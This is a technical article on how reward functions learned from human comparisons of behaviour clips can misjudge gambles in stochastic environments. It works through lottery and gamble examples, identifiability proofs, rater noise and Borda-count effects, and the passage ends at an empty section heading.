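# Chance outcomes and luck in reward learning from comparisons in stochastic environments

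## How comparisons become a reward, and where luck enters

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent receives the reward, a number, after each action, and somebody has to supply the rule for calculating it. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good rule, even though most people can tell good behaviour from bad when they see it. In reward learning from comparisons, a rater watches two short pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. After hundreds or thousands of these choices, an algorithm fits a reward function that would account for them, and the agent trains on that function.

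Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds for each answer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of these comparisons, although the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward for it by hand. Developers of language models later adopted the same method, with people comparing written answers instead of clips.

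The algorithm has to assume how people choose between clips, and it usually assumes that they go by the total reward in each one. Where chance affects what happens, this implies that a foolish bet that succeeded should look better to the rater than a sensible decision that went wrong.

### States, actions and values

In the standard description of a task, an agent in state s takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′. The transition is deterministic if s and a together determine s′, and stochastic if several next states are possible, each with its own probability. An environment with even one stochastic transition is a stochastic environment. Each transition also brings a reward r. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) allows r to depend on s, a and s′, so chance can directly affect the reward as well as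 the next state.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards until the task ends, and the agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return. Two quantities describe how good a position or a move is for an agent that plays as well as possible from then on:

V*(s) = the expected return from state s under the best policy

Q*(s, a) = the average, over the possible next states s′, of r + V*(s′)

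Q* is what an action is worth before anyone knows how chance will fall. V*(s) equals the Q* of the best action available in s, so the gap V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is zero for a best action and positive for any other. (Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The definitions here leave it out, and with discounting the argument below goes through in the same way, each step carrying its own weight.)

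A segment is a short stretch of behaviour: a starting state s₀, an action a₀, the next state s₁, and so on through n steps to a last state sₙ. The rater sees the states and actions, and the algorithm tries to infer the rewards.

### From choices to a reward function

The partial return of a segment, R, is the sum of the rewards within it. The partial-return model turns two such sums into the probability that a rater picks segment A over segment B:

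P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

Dividing top and bottom by exp R(A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

which is the logistic function of the difference in partial return. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. They also allowed for a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, on the grounds that people go on making some mistakes however lopsided the comparison.

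Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the agent's best policy, but it turns a lead of 1 between two segments into a lead of 10, which makes the rater's choice nearly certain. The scale of the fitted rewards therefore reflects how noisy the rater is. As the scale grows, the labels approach a noiseless limit in which the rater always chooses the segment with the larger sum.

Fitting works backwards from the labels. For each pair, write μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0 if the rater picked the first segment, the reverse if the rater picked the second, and one half each for a tie. The cross-entropy loss of a candidate reward function is

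loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(first over second) + μ₂ log P(second over first)]

summed over all the pairs, with P computed from the candidate's rewards. Suppose a candidate gives the first segment a lead of 2. If the rater did pick the first, that pair adds 0.13 to the loss; if the rater picked the second, it adds 2.13. The algorithm adjusts the rewards, in practice the weights of a neural network, until the total is as low as it can get. Everything in the procedure except P is neutral about why people prefer what they prefer. Put another score in place of R and the same loss fits a different reward function to the same answers.

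Most researchers have kept R unchanged. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) observes that most of the literature assumes the partial-return model, then replaces that model.

### Two scores that look beyond the clip

Even without chance, partial return leaves out how good the moves were and what happens after the segment ends. Knox and colleagues describe a task with a reward of −1 per step, in which one two-step segment consists of the best moves available and another of poor ones. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. In another of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before impact, while a second car escapes the same wall with a scrape. The scrape brings a penalty, but the crash has not happened yet, so the car about to crash has the higher partial return.

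Both of the usual repairs bring in V*. The regret of a segment is the expected reward that its decisions gave up:

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)], summed over the steps t = 0 to n − 1

A segment that consists only of best actions has a regret of zero, and any other segment has a positive one. The change in expected return compares the agent's prospects at the end of the segment, plus what it collected on the way, with its prospects at the start:

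change in expected return = R + V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀)

Either score can replace R in the logistic formula, but regret needs a minus sign because lower regret is better. Both scores give the correct result in the car example.

Both also assume that the rater knows a lot. Assmus and colleagues object that a rater who does not know the best policy cannot estimate regret, and their own model requires only a rough idea of how the policy being shown will continue. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, make a related point with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A rater who mistakenly believes that the left edge wraps round to the right will approve of a robot that heads left. If the algorithm has a correct model of the grid and assumes that the rater does too, it infers that the rater values the left edge for its own sake. Their alternative, the bootstrapped return,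 adds to R the rater's own estimate of the last state's value, whether or not that estimate is correct. Luck is a separate problem from what raters know, because it remains even for a rater who knows every probability exactly.

### The luck term

Take one step of a segment. The agent's prospects before it were V*(sₜ). Afterwards the agent has a reward rₜ in hand and prospects of V*(sₜ₊₁). Add and subtract Q*(sₜ, aₜ), the worth of the action before chance intervened, and the change splits in two:

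rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ) = −[V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)] + [rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

The first bracket on the right is the regret of the step. The second is the luck term: what the agent got, less what it could expect to get from that action. Now sum over the segment. On the left each intermediate V* appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, which leaves R + V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀). So

change in expected return = −regret + the sum of the luck terms

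The luck term, rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ), averages zero for any fixed state and action, because Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is defined as the average of rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) over the possible next states. Its sum over a segment also averages zero under any policy, because a policy cannot choose an action based on a random outcome that has not happened yet. But a rater sees only one of the possible outcomes, and the luck in that one need not sum to zero.

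If the transition is deterministic, rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁) equals Q*(sₜ, aₜ), so every luck term is zero and the change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed. The two scores then rank all segments alike and predict the same choice probabilities. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat them as separate models because they cannot be distinguished using data from a deterministic task. The scores differ in one of the paper's examples, where a delivery vehicle moves on a grid with tunnels, and each tunnel sends it out of another tunnel picked at random. If the vehicle enters a tunnel it should have avoided but happens to come out beside its destination, it has positive regret and a large gain in expected return.

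The split is older than its use in reward learning. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues used it in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (2006) to tell good poker players from lucky ones. In their sample hand, Alice holds two jacks and Bob a six and a five. Alice raises, Bob calls, and the next three cards include two more sixes. Bob wins nine small bets from her. They nonetheless judge that Alice outplayed him, partly because her caution on the last card saved her a big bet that most players would have lost. For each deal of the cards, their estimator subtracts the difference between the value of the actual deal and the average value of the possible deals. They prove that each correction has an expected value of zero. In seventy thousand hands between two copies of one program, the estimator cut the standard deviation of the result from 4.9 small bets per hand to 2.1.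 *AIVAT* (2016), another estimator for the same purpose, adds similar corrections for the players' own actions.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) writes the return of any policy as its average return plus a skill part and a luck part. It treats chance as a second player, "nature", whose moves have their own advantages. The reward in that paper depends only on the state and the action, so luck enters only through the value of the next state. The luck term above also covers rewards that depend on chance, as in the next example.

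### A lottery ticket, worked through

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and pays 1,000 with probability 0.001. The expected prize is 1, so Q* of buying is 1 − 2 = −1. Q* of not buying is 0, so V* of the starting state, the larger of the two, is 0. Nothing happens after the draw, so V* of every final state is also 0.

If the agent buys and wins, the partial return is 1,000 − 2 = 998, the regret is 0 − (−1) = 1, and the luck term is 998 + 0 − (−1) = 999. If it buys and loses, the partial return is −2, the regret is again 1, and the luck term is −2 + 0 − (−1) = −1. The identity holds in both cases, since −1 + 999 = 998 and −1 − 1 = −2. The luck term averages to zero, since 0.001 × 999 − 0.999 × 1 = 0.

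| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Luck term | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and win | 998 | 1 | 999 | 998 |
| Buy and lose | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Do not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feeding these scores into the logistic function gives the predicted choices:

| Comparison | By partial return | By regret | By change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win chosen over loss | almost 1 | 0.50 | almost 1 |
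| Win chosen over not buying | almost 1 | 0.27 | almost 1 |
| Loss chosen over not buying | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Partial return ranks the winning ticket highest. Regret treats the two purchases as the same mistake and ranks not buying above both. The change in expected return gives the same ranking as partial return here, but only because the three segments start in the same state and end with no further reward to expect.

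In the last row, all three models have the rater favour not buying over a losing ticket, but the two that count luck do so more strongly, because the loss makes the purchase look worse than it was. Since 999 tickets in 1,000 lose, that row describes nearly every purchase a rater would see. Averaged over wins and losses, a rater who goes by partial return picks the purchase over not buying about 12% of the time, against 27% for one who goes by regret. Luck that averages zero in the score still changes how often raters choose the purchase, because the logistic function is not a straight line.

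These values also depend on where the clip begins and ends. The story has two steps, buying the ticket and then the draw. Buying costs 2 and leaves the agent holding a ticket worth 1 on average, so a clip that stops there has a partial return of −2, a regret of 1, a change in expected return of −1 and a luck term of 0. A clip of a winning draw alone has a regret of 0 and a luck term of 999. The reward function that Christiano and colleagues fit takes an observation and an action as input, so it has to assign the same reward to a winning and a losing purchase at the moment of buying. The rewards can differ only later, once the result is on the screen.

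A rater who judges by outcomes isn't wrong. Winning is better than not playing, and a reward function with the values 998, −2 and 0 is the true one. An agent that knows the odds can use it to calculate that buying is worth −1 on average. Problems arise when the comparisons reveal the order of those three values but not their sizes, which Knox and colleagues prove can happen with noiseless labels, or when the rater uses one score and the algorithm assumes another. Mathematics and simulation can answer much of the question of how luck affects the learned reward.

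The other question is whether raters respond to the decision or to how it turned out. A lottery slide in Knox's talk *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks* labels "Best decision" and "Best outcome" separately, and a rater asked only "which is better?" could reasonably mean either. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge both ways, and that training or interface design can push them toward either. Their regret model assumes that raters judge the decision. For raters who judge what they saw happen, they suggest that the change in expected return fits better, because it includes the effect of luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who have since tested with human raters how much the wording of the question matters, see a use for both kinds of answer. An algorithm can learn from judgments of outcomes that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from judgments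 of decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake.

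## Theory: comparisons that do not reveal whether a gamble is worth taking

To choose between a gamble and a sure thing, an agent needs to know how much it could gain and how much it could lose. A noiseless label shows only which of two segments has the higher score. Knox and colleagues prove, using a task small enough to check by hand, that such labels can leave the best action undetermined, however many comparisons the rater makes.

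### The same labels for a good gamble and a bad one

The agent starts in a state s₀ and acts once. The safe action always brings a reward of 0. The risky action brings a positive reward, r_win, half the time and −10 the other half. Nothing that happens afterwards brings any reward. So

Q*(s₀, safe) = 0

Q*(s₀, risky) = ½ r_win − 5

The gamble is worth taking if r_win is above 10 and a mistake if it is below 10.

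A rater can see only three different segments in this task: the safe action, a gamble that wins and a gamble that loses. Their partial returns are 0, r_win and −10. For every positive r_win, a noiseless rater who judges by partial return prefers the win to both other segments and the safe action to the loss.

Suppose the true value of r_win is 11, so that gambling is worth 0.5 on average. The true rewards of 11, 0 and −10 fit every label, but so do rewards of 9, 0 and −10, under which gambling is worth −0.5 and the best policy is to play safe. Both reward functions reach the lowest possible loss, and further comparisons would only repeat the same labels. Identifiability requires that every reward function with the lowest loss on unlimited data lead to the same best policies as the true one, which is not the case here. This example is the stochastic proof of Theorem 3.2 in Knox and colleagues'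 paper, which states that there is a task in which noiseless partial-return labels do not identify the best policy.

The change in expected return has the same problem as partial return because it ranks these three segments in the same order, as it did with the lottery ticket. Under regret, the win and the loss have the same score, and whether that score is better or worse than the safe action's depends on r_win. The counterexample therefore doesn't apply to the regret model, which Knox and colleagues prove is identifiable in general.

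### What the algorithm learns from such labels

In the fitted rewards, the win scores higher than the safe action by an amount *a*, and the safe action scores higher than the loss by an amount *b*. The gamble looks worth taking when *a* is larger than *b*. The labels establish only that both amounts are positive.

An algorithm still has to choose specific rewards, and it usually does so by fitting the logistic formula, even when the labels are noiseless. Knox and colleagues do this in their simulations, and the simulated rater that Christiano and colleagues used alongside their human ones also always chose the segment with the higher true reward. If a dataset has equally many comparisons of each pair, and each of the three segments has its own adjustable reward starting at 0, the first adjustment raises the win's reward, by 0.1 say, because the win is preferred to both other segments. The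 loss is preferred to neither, so its reward falls by 0.1. The safe action is preferred to the loss but not to the win, so its two adjustments cancel. Every later adjustment preserves this symmetry, so the win and the loss always have equal and opposite rewards and the safe action stays at 0. The gamble's average learned reward is therefore exactly 0, the same as the safe action's, whether r_win is 11 or 9.

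The rewards also never stop growing, because a larger lead always brings the predicted probabilities a little closer to 1. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that when gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce the loss) fits a logistic model to labels that the model can match perfectly, the fitted numbers grow with the logarithm of the number of adjustments. Their proportions approach those of the solution that makes the smallest lead as large as possible for numbers of a given overall size. For the three segments, those proportions are 1, 0 and −1, from any starting point.

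With even odds, this leaves the agent's choice to whatever breaks the tie, such as how often each pair appears in the data. Applied to this task, a further theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that a − b approaches the natural logarithm of the number of win-against-safe comparisons divided by the number of safe-against-loss comparisons. If the dataset has 600 of the first kind and 400 of the second, the gamble ends up about 0.2 ahead of playing safe, and the agent gambles. If the counts are reversed, it plays safe, and in both cases the stakes make no difference. Starting weights and the optimisation method can matter too. A penalty on large rewards, which Christiano and colleagues used, keeps the learned rewards finite, but with balanced data it leaves the tie in place.

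When the odds are uneven, an agent that has learned the proportions 1, 0 and −1 chooses by the odds alone. A gamble that wins 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.1 is worth −99.1 on average, but its fitted value is positive because the algorithm has learned a win and a loss of the same size, and wins are more common. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) opens with a similar choice, between a risky action that is "usually good, occasionally catastrophic" and a safe one that is always mediocre.

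The same rule makes the agent too cautious about long shots. It would rightly turn down the lottery ticket from the previous section, but it would also turn down a ticket at the same price and odds that paid 10,000 instead of 1,000, which is worth 8 on average. The agent can err in either direction because the labels lack information that the decision depends on, so the counterexample doesn't show that the partial-return model favours gambling.

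### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Knox and colleagues explain the failure with a distinction from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much somebody wants it. An ordinal utility function only has to reproduce the order of preference among sure outcomes, so any numbers in the same order work equally well, such as 11, 0 and −10, or 9, 0 and −10, or 1,000, 0 and −1. A cardinal utility function also fixes the ratios between differences. One can still add the same amount to all its numbers or multiply them all by the same positive factor, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, because neither change alters those ratios.

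The order of outcomes is enough for a person who can choose any outcome outright, but choosing between lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached, also requires the ratios of the differences in value between outcomes. Choices between lotteries reveal these ratios. An experimenter can offer somebody either a safe outcome worth 0 or a gamble that wins with probability p and loses otherwise, then vary p until the person no longer cares which they get. If the win is worth 11 and the loss −10, that happens at p = 10/21, about 0.476. If the win is worth 9, it happens at p = 10/19, about 0.526. The agent faces a p of 0.5, which lies between the two, so a single answer to the question "would you take this bet?" would distinguish the two reward functions, which no number of comparisons between finished segments can do.

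Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) develop a general theory of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each kind of data, they work out which changes to the reward function would leave unlimited data of that kind unaltered, and then check whether those changes could alter the best policy. Comparisons between lotteries over complete courses of behaviour determine the reward function except for rescaling, changes in situations the agent can never reach, and adjustments that add the same amount to every complete course of behaviour. None of these affects which policies are best from the start. Most of the other kinds of data they study are also enough to determine the best policies, as long as the agent stays in the environment where it learned. They single out noiseless comparisons as an exception, because order alone is "insufficient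 in stochastic environments".

### Do mistakes by the rater supply the missing sizes?

Real raters make mistakes, and the logistic formula assumes they make fewer when one segment's lead over the other is larger. The frequency of mistakes on a pair therefore reveals the size of the lead. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and noise of exactly this form, comparisons between all possible segments determine the reward of every possible transition, so noisy labels are then more informative than noiseless ones.

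To decide whether to gamble, the algorithm needs enough data to tell which of two rare mistakes is rarer, the rater choosing the safe action over the win or choosing the loss over the safe action. At r_win = 11, the formula gives the first mistake a probability of 1/(1 + e¹¹), or about once in 59,900 comparisons. At r_win = 9, it happens about once in 8,100. The second mistake happens about once in 22,000 comparisons in both cases, so mistakes about the win are rarer at 11 and mistakes about the loss are rarer at 9.

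Christiano and colleagues asked their raters for between several hundred and several thousand comparisons per task. Suppose a rater makes 3,000 comparisons of each pair here. The chance that none contains a mistake, which would make the dataset identical to the noiseless one, is 83% at r_win = 11 and 60% at r_win = 9.

These figures depend on the size of the rewards relative to the noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) divides each lead by a noise scale β before applying the logistic function, so doubling β has the same effect on the labels as halving every reward. The last column below assumes r_win is 11 and gives approximately how many comparisons of each pair are needed for the less likely mistake to also be the less frequent one in the data about 98% of the time.

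| Noise scale β | Safe chosen over win, r_win = 11 | Safe chosen over win, r_win = 9 | Loss chosen over safe | Comparisons of each pair needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 3.6 billion | 1 in 66 million | 1 in 490 million | 3 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 59,900 | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 22,000 | 300,000 |
| 5 | 10.0% | 14.2% | 11.9% | 2,100 |
| 10 | 25.0% | 28.9% | 26.9% | 4,200 |
| 100 | 47.3% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 320,000 |

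At β = 5 the rater errs often enough for a few thousand comparisons to settle the question. At β = 100 the answers are too close to coin flips to show the difference between 11 and 10. At β = 1 and below, the logistic function is so close to 1 that a large lead and a much larger one predict nearly the same answers. Its slope at a lead of 10 is about e⁻¹⁰, so a tiny error in the estimated probability becomes a huge error in the estimated reward. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces a known weakness of reward learning for language models to this slope. The guarantees for earlier algorithms require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The sizes of rewards are therefore harder to learn when the stakes are high, which is when an agent most needs them.

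Careless mistakes make the informative ones harder to detect. A rater who answers 10% of comparisons at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, gets at least 5% of the answers wrong on every pair. The informative mistakes at β = 1 still occur, a few in every 100,000, but telling them apart from the careless ones would take about 570 million comparisons of each pair. That estimate assumes that the rater is exactly as careless about wins as about losses.

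If the noise can differ from pair to pair, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the rewards. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a wide range of rewards can then fit the same choice probabilities, including any rewards that put the compared options in the right order. In this task, a rater with a true r_win of 11 and ordinary attention has the same choice probabilities as a rater with an r_win of 9 who is 11/9 times as sensitive when comparing the win with the safe action and 21/19 times as sensitive when comparing it with the loss. Only an assumption about attention can rule out the second rater.

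Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise a more basic doubt about whether the frequency of mistakes measures importance. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are almost identical, so the logistic model assigns the two improvements about the same value. They add that a typical dataset compares any given pair of answers only once, so nobody observes these frequencies.

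### Other sources of information about size

Theorem 3.2 states that noiseless labels fail in at least one task. It does not establish how common such tasks are, and in Knox and colleagues' simulated gambles the partial-return model sometimes, but not always, leads to the best policy.

The theorem's second proof shows that comparisons can also fail in a task without chance, when the segments are too short. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step with a penalty of 10 or in two steps with a penalty of 4 each. The two-step route is better, but it would be worse if each of its steps had a penalty of 6. A rater who compares single steps gives the same labels in both cases, because each step of the two-step route has the smaller penalty. Longer segments would solve this problem by letting the rater compare whole routes, but they would not help with the one-shot gamble, where a longer segment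 contains nothing new.

Comparisons would reveal whether the gamble is worth taking if the agent could gamble repeatedly. A segment with one win and one loss has a partial return of 1 if r_win is 11 and −1 if r_win is 9, so a noiseless rater comparing it with two safe actions would answer differently in the two cases. For the gamble with a 0.9 chance of winning, the deciding comparison is between a segment of nine wins and one loss and a segment of ten safe actions. Skalse and colleagues show that how much comparisons reveal depends on the environment. In some environments, the noiseless order of all possible segments determines the reward function up to its scale, while in others it determines little beyond the order of the individual rewards and which of them are zero.

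Intermediate outcomes can help noisy raters in a similar way. A rater who almost never errs between 0 and 11 will err fairly often between 0 and 2, or between 2 and 4, and the algorithm can add up these small differences. The method that Chen and colleagues propose for language models also relies on closer comparisons. It regularly replaces the model that supplies the second answer with a more recent version, which keeps the two answers close enough in quality for the choice to be informative. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed then grows only polynomially with the range of the rewards. The one-shot gamble has no outcomes between the win and the safe action, so neither approach can help there.

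Resemblance between outcomes can also carry some information about the size of the differences between them. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this with simulated items, each described by 20 numerical attributes, and noiseless labels on 50 pairs. They measured the correlation between the true and learned sizes of the differences, where 0 means the model learned nothing about size and 1 is ideal. An ordinary logistic fit reached 0.53, because finding one function of the attributes that ordered all the pairs correctly also constrained the sizes. Their own method reached 0.67 by also using simulated response times, since people answer faster when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds response times particularly useful for strong preferences, where the choices themselves are saturated.

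A developer choosing between two language models has to weigh a large improvement on one question against small improvements on others, much as a gambler weighs a win against a loss. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can always pick the better model. They therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices, though some of that advantage may come simply from being trained on the money scale.

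## Theory: when the rater and the reward model respond to different things

So far, the rater has judged by partial return, and the algorithm has modeled the rater this way, fitting separate rewards to a win and a loss. In practice, the rater and the reward model can respond to different things. Many reward models take only the state and the action as input, so they give a winning gamble and a losing one the same reward, even though the rater can tell them apart. Some raters judge the choice rather than its outcome, while the algorithm treats their answers as judgments of the outcome. Either mismatch can leave the agent with a bad policy, even with unlimited data.

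### A reward that cannot depend on the outcome

Suppose a safe action always gives 0, while a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. The gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 on average, so the agent should play safe. But a noiseless rater who compares finished gambles with the safe action by partial return prefers the gamble whenever it won, which is 90% of the time.

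The learned reward has one number for gambling and one for playing safe. Call the difference d. The logistic formula predicts that the rater picks the gamble with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and the loss is lowest when this prediction equals the actual frequency p. Solving for d gives

d = log(p / (1 − p))

where log is the natural logarithm. Comparisons between a winning gamble and a losing one have no effect on d, because both have the same learned reward and the formula predicts a coin flip whatever that reward is.

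At p = 0.9, d is log 9, or about 2.2, so the agent gambles and loses 9.1 on average each time. The formula doesn't include the size of the loss, so d would be the same for a loss of 2 or of a million. If the gamble instead wins 100 with probability 0.1 and loses 1 with probability 0.9, it is worth 9.1 on average, but d is about −2.2 and the agent turns it down. When a gamble has more than two possible outcomes, p is the chance that it beats the safe action. The algorithm therefore favours the gamble when its median outcome is better than the safe one, although the right choice depends on the mean.

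With more data, the estimate gets closer to 2.2. It stays finite because no pair of numbers can fit both the comparisons that the gamble won and the ones that it lost. When a win and a loss had separate rewards, noiseless labels let the rewards grow without limit.

A noisy rater who follows the logistic function does a little better. This rater picks a winning gamble over the safe action 73% of the time and a losing one almost never, so they prefer the gamble in 0.9 × 0.731, or about 66%, of comparisons. That makes d about 0.65, and the agent still gambles. With more noise, d turns negative, as it should, once the noise scale β from the previous section passes about 4.5. At β = 100 it is about −8.3 on the original scale, close to the true −9.1, because the logistic function is almost straight near zero, so averaging a very noisy rater's choices is almost the same as averaging the rewards.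 But a rater with a β of 100 would choose a loss of 100 over nothing 27% of the time, and few people are that careless about large losses.

A reward that depends only on the state and the action would lead the agent to choose correctly at these odds if it assigned −9.1 to the gamble. The problem comes from fitting this reward to comparisons. If the rater instead scored each outcome on a numerical scale, ordinary least-squares regression would converge to the average score.

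### Hidden context and the Borda count

The formula for d is the two-option case of a result that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call any information that affects a rater's answers but does not reach the reward model "hidden context". Most of their examples concern differences between people or between instructions, but an outcome that only the rater sees also fits the definition.

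The Borda count is a voting rule that scores a candidate by its average position on the voters' lists. In reward learning, an option's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the options in the dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the learned rewards rank the options by Borda count. At the lowest loss, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Since an option's predicted wins increase with its reward, options that win more often get higher rewards.

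A second identity in the paper helps explain why the size of the stakes doesn't affect the Borda count. For each way chance could fall, an option has a percentile, roughly the share of other options it beats. Its Borda count is the average of these percentiles, whereas its expected value is the average of its outcomes. A loss of 1 and a loss of 100 both rank below a safe 0, so they lower the Borda count equally.

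With three or more options, the learned ranking can contradict the majority of the comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, option A gives 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, B gives 3 with probability 0.9 and 1 otherwise, and C always gives 2.

| Option | Expected value | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
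| B | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

Each option counts as half a win against itself. A is worth more than twice as much as B and beats it in most comparisons, but the algorithm ranks B higher because B beats C so reliably. Without C in the dataset, A would rank first.

The ranking can therefore depend on which alternatives the developer included. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with noisy labels and two equally common types of user. Option one is worth 6 to the first type and 3 to the second, option two is worth 1 and 9, and option three is worth 4 to both. When option three makes up 2% of the sampled answers, option two ranks above option one. At 4% the order reverses, even with infinite data. The arithmetic would be the same if a coin toss seen only by the rater decided which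 set of values applied. The paper also proves that direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, also ranks answers by Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by expected value when the luck of each option is independent and has the same distribution, apart from some unusual distributions. Two delivery routes with the same chances of the same delays might come close to meeting this condition. A gamble and a sure thing don't meet it, because only the gamble involves luck.

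In their simulation, only some options are risky. Each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are worth exactly a, while options of 0.8 or more are worth either 2a or nothing, with equal probability. Every option therefore has an expected value of a, so the best option is 1. But the Borda count falls from 0.9 just below the threshold to 0.45 just above it, and the learned rewards followed the Borda count closely. An agent that maximised them would choose an option just below 0.8 instead of the better ones above it.

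A better algorithm could not solve this problem with the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with a counterexample much like the one in the previous section. Compared with a sure 0, a gamble at even odds between 3 and −1 gets the same labels as one between 1 and −3, although only the first is better than 0 on average.

Hidden context also arises when raters judge by different criteria. In the earlier example of the gamble worth −9.1, suppose that some noiseless raters judge how the gamble turned out, while others judge whether it was a good decision. The second group always chooses the safe action. If a share x of the answers comes from the first group, the gamble wins 0.9x of its comparisons. The learned reward therefore favours the gamble once x exceeds five-ninths, or about 56%, which can lead the agent to take it.

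### When the credit can move to the outcome

One remedy is to give the reward model the next state as a third input, so that a win and a loss can have different rewards. Another is to show longer clips. A reward that depends on a state and an action never uses the last state of a clip, because that state has no action paired with it. If the clip ends as the gamble resolves, the rater sees the result, but the reward model receives only the starting state and the decision to gamble. One more step would begin in the winning or losing state, so its reward could account for the rater's preference.

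Suppose each kind of step has its own adjustable reward, and the algorithm fits noiseless labels by gradient descent. The result of Soudry and colleagues described earlier then implies that all the credit moves to the outcome, as the rewards approach fixed proportions: 1 for the step after a win, −1 for the step after a loss, and 0 for the decision to gamble and both steps of the safe clip.

But this does not help the agent at the original odds because, as in the previous section, these proportions make it choose by the odds alone. It does help when the odds change. An agent that knows the chance of winning has fallen to 10% will calculate a value of −0.8 for gambling and play safe, whereas with the state-and-action reward it would have kept gambling.

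With enough noisy labels, moving the credit can also correct the original choice. The agent only needs to learn that the loss is worse than −9, where the gamble breaks even. But the rater makes mistakes about large losses so rarely that ruling out a smaller loss with 95% confidence would take about 24,000 comparisons without a mistake.

An outcome feature also has to be available when the reward model scores a choice. It can't be used to score a choice before the outcome is known, for example when raters have ranked a language model's past forecasts by realised outcomes but the reward model has to score new forecasts in advance.

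### Judgments of decisions, read as rewards

The opposite mismatch arises when the rater ignores luck and the algorithm does not account for this. In the safe-or-risky task with r_win = 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average at even odds. A rater who judges by regret assigns zero regret to gambling, whether it won or lost, and a regret of 0.5 to the safe action. With noisy labels, this rater prefers a gamble to the safe action 62% of the time, whether the gamble won or lost, and is indifferent between a win and a loss.

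An algorithm that assumes partial return fits these answers by giving the win and the loss the same reward, 0.5 above that of the safe action. With noiseless labels, the win and the loss would still tie and beat the safe action, but by an arbitrary amount. These rewards are absurd as descriptions of what happened, since they make losing 10 as good as winning 11. But at even odds they lead the agent to gamble, which is correct.

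Suppose the chance of winning now falls to 10%. The gamble is worth 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 10 = −7.9, so the agent should stop gambling. The agent recalculates with the new odds, but both outcomes have the same learned reward, so it still values the gamble 0.5 above playing safe, and would do so even if it were certain to lose.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine this mistake in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The optimal advantage of an action is

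A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

which is the regret of one step with the sign reversed. The partial-return algorithm fits a sum of some function over the steps of each segment. If the rater's answers follow regret, the function that fits is A*, and the algorithm then passes it to the agent as a reward.

### Why the mistake often does no harm

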